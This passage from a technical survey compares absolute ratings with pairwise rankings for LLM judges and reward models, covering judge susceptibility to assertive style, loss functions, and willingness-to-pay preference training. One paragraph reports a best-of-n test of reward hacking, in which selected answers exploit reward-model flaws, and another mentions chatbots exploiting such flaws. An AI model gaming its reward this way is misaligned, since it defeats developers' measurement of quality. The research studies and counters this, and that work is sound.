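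All three styles had about the same effect. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. Rankings flipped in 38% of cases for Llama-3.3-70B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B. But a flip is only a change from the judge's own earlier verdict, which may have been wrong. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite to show how many flips rewording alone would cause.

Ratings might also resist flattery because they are insensitive to differences of any kind. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but its ratings would be useless. Another result from the study makes insensitivity a serious possibility. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases and the rankings in only 2% to 7%. These ties were correct, but an insensitive judge would have produced them too.

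The researchers therefore also tested answers of unequal quality. Each prompt had three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. One answer followed all three, and the other broke at least one. Without added style, ratings and rankings both generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of rankings, most of all when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of ratings stayed about the same.

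So the ratings were sensitive to broken instructions but mostly not to tone. This is good evidence for rating answers against clear, checkable criteria. It is weaker evidence for rating open-ended quality, where a judge can give tied scores to answers it can tell apart, as GPT-5 did.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found both an advantage and a disadvantage to comparing answers. They used 319 misleading pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but didn't. They also used two sets of ordinary pairs, from MT-Bench and the chat part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows how often four judges matched the human preference.

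| Judge | Misleading pairs: ratings / rankings | MT-Bench: ratings / rankings | RewardBench chat: ratings / rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% / 36% | 52% / 61% | 76% / 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% / 68% | 62% / 67% | 92% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% / 78% | 55% / 68% | 89% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 86% | 52% / 69% | 90% / 94% |

Ratings were more accurate than rankings on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. Their advantage on the misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so newer judges may be harder to mislead in this way.

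Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that an LLM judge gave for wrong rankings. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but gave the problem too little weight. The researchers then had judges write an assessment of each answer alone before comparing the two. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%, the same as for ratings. On MT-Bench it fell from 67% to 64%, still above the 62% for ratings.

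### Which protocol is more accurate on ordinary answers?

The MT-Bench results exaggerate the advantage of rankings. The judges there gave whole-number ratings, so some of the errors were ties. On RewardBench, which allows no ties, the researchers used probability-weighted ratings, and rankings had an advantage of 4 to 12 points. Measuring accuracy against the human labels also favours rankings, because those labels are choices between two answers. If people attend to different things when comparing answers than when rating them, an LLM judge that also compares should match their choices more often, even if its verdicts are no better otherwise.

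Reference labels can also favor ratings. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on replies that challenge hateful messages. Experts had scored each reply separately for qualities such as relevance and coherence, and the researchers converted those scores into reference labels for pairs, which favors ratings because they use the same format as the experts' scores. Even so, neither rating nor ranking was consistently better across 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality. The difference was not statistically significant for replies to the same message (p = 0.073) or to different ones (p = 0.188).

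Many of the models gave every reply the same rating, so all their pairs became ties and kappa was zero. When a model did vary its ratings, they could agree with the experts more than its comparisons did. On coherence, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 with the experts when it rated the replies and 0.25 when it compared them. Both figures are low, so neither method matched the experts closely.

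Rankings can also lose their advantage when there are more than two answers. On the 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the reference 80.6% of the time when comparing and 60.5% when rating, with ties counted as half right. But when Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers, comparing all six pairs worked less well than rating each answer. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random choice with ratings and 12% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 80% with ratings and 69% with comparisons. An incomplete set of comparisons covering 3,741 prompts gave the opposite result, with 21% for ratings and 51% for comparisons. The result for pairs therefore doesn't show which method is better for larger sets.

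### What badly calibrated ratings still contain

Wang and Shah (2019) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that reviewers' scores contain useful information beyond their order, even if nobody knows how the reviewers' scales differ. Many researchers believe that only the order matters, because people use rating scales differently.

The simplest case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. A reviewer may use the scale harshly, leniently or erratically, but always gives a better item a higher score than a worse one. With only one item each, the reviewers can't provide a ranking, so anyone using rankings has to guess and is right half the time.

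Picking the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better. If one reviewer's scores are always higher than the other's, the winner depends only on who reviewed which item. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule always beats guessing. A rule with some randomness does:

probability of picking the higher-scored item = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

Here w can be any function that rises with the gap between the scores and stays between 0 and 1, such as gap / (1 + gap).

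In their example, the items are worth 4 and 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1 and 8, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.94 because the gap is large. If the reviewers swap items, the worse item scores higher, 6 to 5, but the gap is so small that the rule still picks the better item with probability 0.25. The average is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

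This works because each reviewer scores the better item higher, so the better item's lead over the worse one, summed across both assignments, must be positive. If one assignment puts the worse item ahead, the other puts the better item ahead by a larger margin. Large gaps are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, even on uncalibrated scales.

The proof guarantees that scores have some advantage, but it may be small. It compares scores with the order implied by those same scores, not with a fresh side-by-side choice. In the example, one reviewer who saw both items would have been enough to decide which was better. Wang and Shah had in mind work such as peer review, in which reviewers spend real time on each item. They exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings and rankings are often easier and faster to give.

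## Does the choice of protocol change the trained model, or only its score?

The choice of protocol can change the trained model. It may also determine which model looks better, but the best-known evidence for this is thin. In the 2023 experiment, people who compared answers preferred the model trained on rankings, while people who rated answers saw almost no difference. Later work on reward models suggests that the form of the feedback matters less than whether training takes into account how much better one answer is than the other.

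### A reversal of 0.7 points

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Both reward models were versions of Alpaca-7B, which had also written the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The researchers dropped pairs ranked "equal", which left about 24,600 rankings, roughly the same as the number of ratings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and judges compared these picks with DaVinci-003's answers using both ratings and rankings.

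When people ranked the answers, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer had a win rate of 33.9%. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2% and the rankings-trained one to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on a random answer by 5 points and the rankings-trained one by 4.3. Which model looks better therefore depends on how people evaluate the answers, which the researchers call evaluation inconsistency.

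A gap of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is far too small to establish a reversal. For a win rate near 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 553), or 2.1 points, if there are no ties, and about 1.6 points if 40% of the verdicts are ties. The 95% margin on the difference between two models is then roughly 4 to 6 points, though the true margin is probably narrower because both models are likely to do well on the same prompts. The 5.9-point lead under rankings is near the edge of that margin or beyond it. With a lead of only 0.7 points under ratings, the true difference could easily be zero or slightly favor the other model.

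The human results therefore fit a simpler explanation, that the rankings-trained model really was better and ratings were too coarse to show it. Ratings produced more ties than rankings in the first experiment, and ties shrink any lead. The experiment also used no human feedback in training, so it can't show whether human ratings and human rankings would produce different models.

### When the same AI trains and judges

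The researchers ran three more checks with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. Each pair of win rates in the table lists the ratings-trained model first and the rankings-trained model second. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many points the rankings-trained model's lead changes by when the evaluation switches from ratings to rankings.

| Experiment | Judge | Evaluated by rankings | Evaluated by ratings | Change in lead |
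|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | 39.2% / 45.1% | Gains of 5.0 / 4.3 points | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.9% / 47.3% | 47.7% / 42.0% | 9.1 |
| Ratings converted to an order | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% / 47.3% | 46% / 42.0% | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% / 43.3% | 44.0% / 43.0% | 2.3 |

The first check replaced Alpaca with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller and older network, as the reward model. The second converted the ratings into an order, dropped the ties and trained with the ranking loss. The pattern remained even though both reward models now had the same training objective, so the difference between the two loss functions can't fully explain it. The two checks share the same rankings-trained model, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

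For the third check, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 5,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Alpaca on each set of picks. Only this check changed the language model's weights, and it has the smallest gaps, 1.3 points under rankings and 1.0 under ratings, both well within sampling error.

The crossover with RoBERTa is too large to come from noise alone. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings were two noisy measures of the same quality, the reward model trained on the cleaner data would tend to win under both protocols. Instead, each reward model wins under the protocol it was trained on, so the two protocols must favour different answers.

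But GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training feedback and judged the results. Its ratings had quirks, some presumably caused by a prompt that told it to reason before scoring. The ratings-trained reward model learned to predict those quirks, which then counted in its favour when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the results. The crossover is good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo applied different standards under two particular prompts. People are more independent judges because they had no part in the training feedback, and when they judge the results, the crossover shrinks to 0.7 points on one side.

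Some developers guard against this problem by evaluating in two ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots in production, describes two reward models trained on the same preference data. One scores each answer alone, and the other compares two answers and picks the better one. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but the developers calculate win rates with both, which makes it harder for a chatbot to look good merely by exploiting flaws in the first. However, both reward models learn from comparisons, so they may share any biases in that data.

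### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

A fairer test of the training data needs ratings and preferences for the same answers, which Wang and colleagues had in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training objective | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
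|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With this many tasks, sampling error is around half a point, so regression (93.0) and weighted Bradley-Terry (92.7) are effectively tied. Plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores preference strength, scored lower than both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it.

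The weighted loss and the margin loss treat a strong preference differently. Suppose the preferred answer in a "much better" pair already leads by 2. The slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart, is 0.12 for the plain loss, 0.36 for the weighted loss and 0.73 for the margin loss. The margin loss pushes hardest because a lead of 2 is smaller than the margin it requires. That is reasonable only if one unit of reward corresponds to one step on the annotators' scale, which nothing ensures and the weighted loss does not assume.

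The weighted version gained another point when its training started from the regression model, probably because the scores and preferences contain partly different information. The researchers then extrapolated the change in weights between the two models and reached 94.1, the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

Preference strength made much less difference to the language models themselves. Wang and colleagues tried all three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points. All three were slightly below the starting model's 55.7. The choice of algorithm mattered far more. Two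 reinforcement learning algorithms that used the reward model that scored 94.1 reached 58.6 and 85.0.

This comparison tests only one of the two differences between ratings and rankings. The annotators scored the answers side by side, so it can't show what happens when they see each answer alone. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also converted the scores into preferences, but these were comparatively poor for training Bradley-Terry models. The conversion loses the preferences annotators had between answers they scored equally.

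### Training on scores and comparisons together

Reward models can also learn from both kinds of feedback at once. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one network two outputs. The first learns from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The second learns to predict scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, using squared error. Training adds the two losses, so both kinds of feedback shape the internal representation of an answer that the two outputs share.

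With 2 billion parameters and 40,000 comparisons, the joint model's comparison output scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a model trained on comparisons alone. With 400,000 comparisons, the scores were 72.8 and 68.2. The attribute output also improved, from 66.0 to 79.9 in a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the joint model was trained on two datasets and each model it was compared with on only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

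The researchers also tested for reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They increased n in best-of-n from 1 to 405 and scored the selected answers with a larger "gold" reward model. With the small comparison-only model, the gold scores eventually fell as n grew, whereas with the joint model they kept rising. But with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on unfamiliar prompts, comparisons alone produced no obvious hacking. The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, so it is not a neutral standard for judging the two forms of feedback.

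In one best-of-n test, averaging the separately trained comparison and attribute models did worse than using the comparison model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

Joint training raises the question of what to do when scores and comparisons conflict. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *TrustRoboReward* when training reward models to judge videos of robots. The scores and comparisons came from GPT-5-mini and gave opposite orderings for 20.15% of the training pairs. The researchers treated the comparisons as correct and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them.

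For example, suppose comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and then rounds up. The new scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5, with no reversals, but two videos with different ranks now have the same score.

For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the overall result on human-annotated tests from 77.09 to 77.96. Agreement between the model's own scores and its comparisons rose from 64.81% to 71.90%. However, the model trained on the edited data also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Without that stage, its overall result was 76.59, below the 77.09 achieved with the unedited data, so editing alone made the model more consistent but not more accurate. The method also depends on the comparisons being right. The study gives some support for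 this, since every model tested matched human judgements more closely when comparing than when scoring.

NVIDIA also trained the generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* on both ratings and rankings. The training used reinforcement learning that checks the model's predictions against an annotated ranking and a helpfulness score annotated for each answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a reward model trained in the same framework.

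### Why rankings may not identify the best model

The results so far suggest that preference strength is useful. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this kind of information is necessary. They prove that no training method using only rankings of answers to the same prompt can always find the model that a developer would prefer.

Two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose models A and B behave identically except on a medical question and a request for a slogan. A answers the medical question correctly, while B makes a dangerous mistake, but B writes a catchier slogan. A developer who values the correct medical answer at 100 and the better slogan at 1 prefers A. Another developer runs an advertising service that nobody asks for medical advice, so she values the medical answer at 1 and the slogan at 100, and prefers B.

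Both developers rank A ahead on the medical question and B ahead on the slogan, so their datasets are identical. A training method that uses only these rankings must give both developers the same model, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more rankings doesn't help, because the two developers would rank the answers the same way again.

Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss on 27 of them was higher than at the start, even though the average loss fell.

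Some kinds of ordinal feedback would settle this case, such as the developers saying which model they preferred overall or which of the two improvements mattered more. Rankings fail here because each one covers a single prompt and gives no information about how much that prompt matters.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, training minimises

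willingness-to-pay loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where r is the reward. A fix worth $5 then justifies giving up four fixes worth $1 each. They argue that a 1-to-5 scale can't support such sums, since a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 and the steps need not be equal. Money has a meaningful zero and equal steps, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator. To allow for people who name high or low prices in general, the researchers divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation.

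Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that naming a price made each task take about 6–10% longer. In one example with a high price, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In another with a low price, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, DPO with prices chose the preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The two methods gave different results in only 48 cases, where DPO with prices was right far more often (92% against 33%). So rankings were usually sufficient, but prices helped when they weren't. The same annotators supplied the prices and the overall verdicts, which may have made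 the two more consistent than they would be in practice.

The results for ordinary chatbot training are weaker. On Arena-Hard, the model trained with prices won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the model trained on rankings won 3.8%. This is a relative gain of 55%, but both models lost nearly every time, and the researchers report no significance test. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% with prices and 51.1% without, barely better than chance. Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained with prices did better when the answers differed in substance and worse when they differed in style, as one would expect if prices direct training towards important errors.

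These figures also depend heavily on the setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, the price-trained model favoured the preferred answer on 65% of pairs, and the other model did so on 50%. With a stricter limit, both did so on only 34%.

The advantage was much larger in a simulation, about 50% more reward, but a reward model both supplied exact differences as training labels and scored the results. Real annotators are much noisier. The five annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of examples.

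The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. If people overstated every price by the same factor, the best model would stay the same, because multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change which model is best. It would matter if they overstated prices more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for example by naming a high price for medical accuracy because that seems responsible.

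### What comparisons can still recover

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. This is a good defense of comparisons for methods like best-of-n. Best-of-64 chooses among 64 answers to each prompt separately, so a better answer to one prompt never makes the answer to another worse, and the two-prompt problem doesn't arise. It can arise in fine-tuning, because all prompts share the same weights.

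Comparisons can also show how much better one answer is than another, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the better answer 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough comparisons, a neural network can recover the true rewards up to an added constant, which is enough for the two developers' problem. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it assumes annotators never make mistakes.

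Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so there is no frequency to measure. Sun and colleagues answer that the network doesn't need repeated verdicts on the same pair, because it can learn from many pairs with similar features. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that frequencies show how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat correcting the spelling and removing the advice as equally large improvements.

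Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because their prices don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is less convincing because, in Sun and colleagues' account, the model assumes a logistic distribution for annotators' errors, not for how the true differences vary from pair to pair.

Comparing answers to different prompts might reveal more. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes mistakes less likely. In their example, doubling the spread of quality raises annotators' accuracy from 67% to 78%. Such comparisons could also help with the two-prompt problem. If a developer ranked the dangerous medical answer below both slogans and the correct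 one above both, the medical improvement would have to be larger than the difference between the slogans. But people may have no stable opinion about whether a slogan is better than a piece of medical advice.
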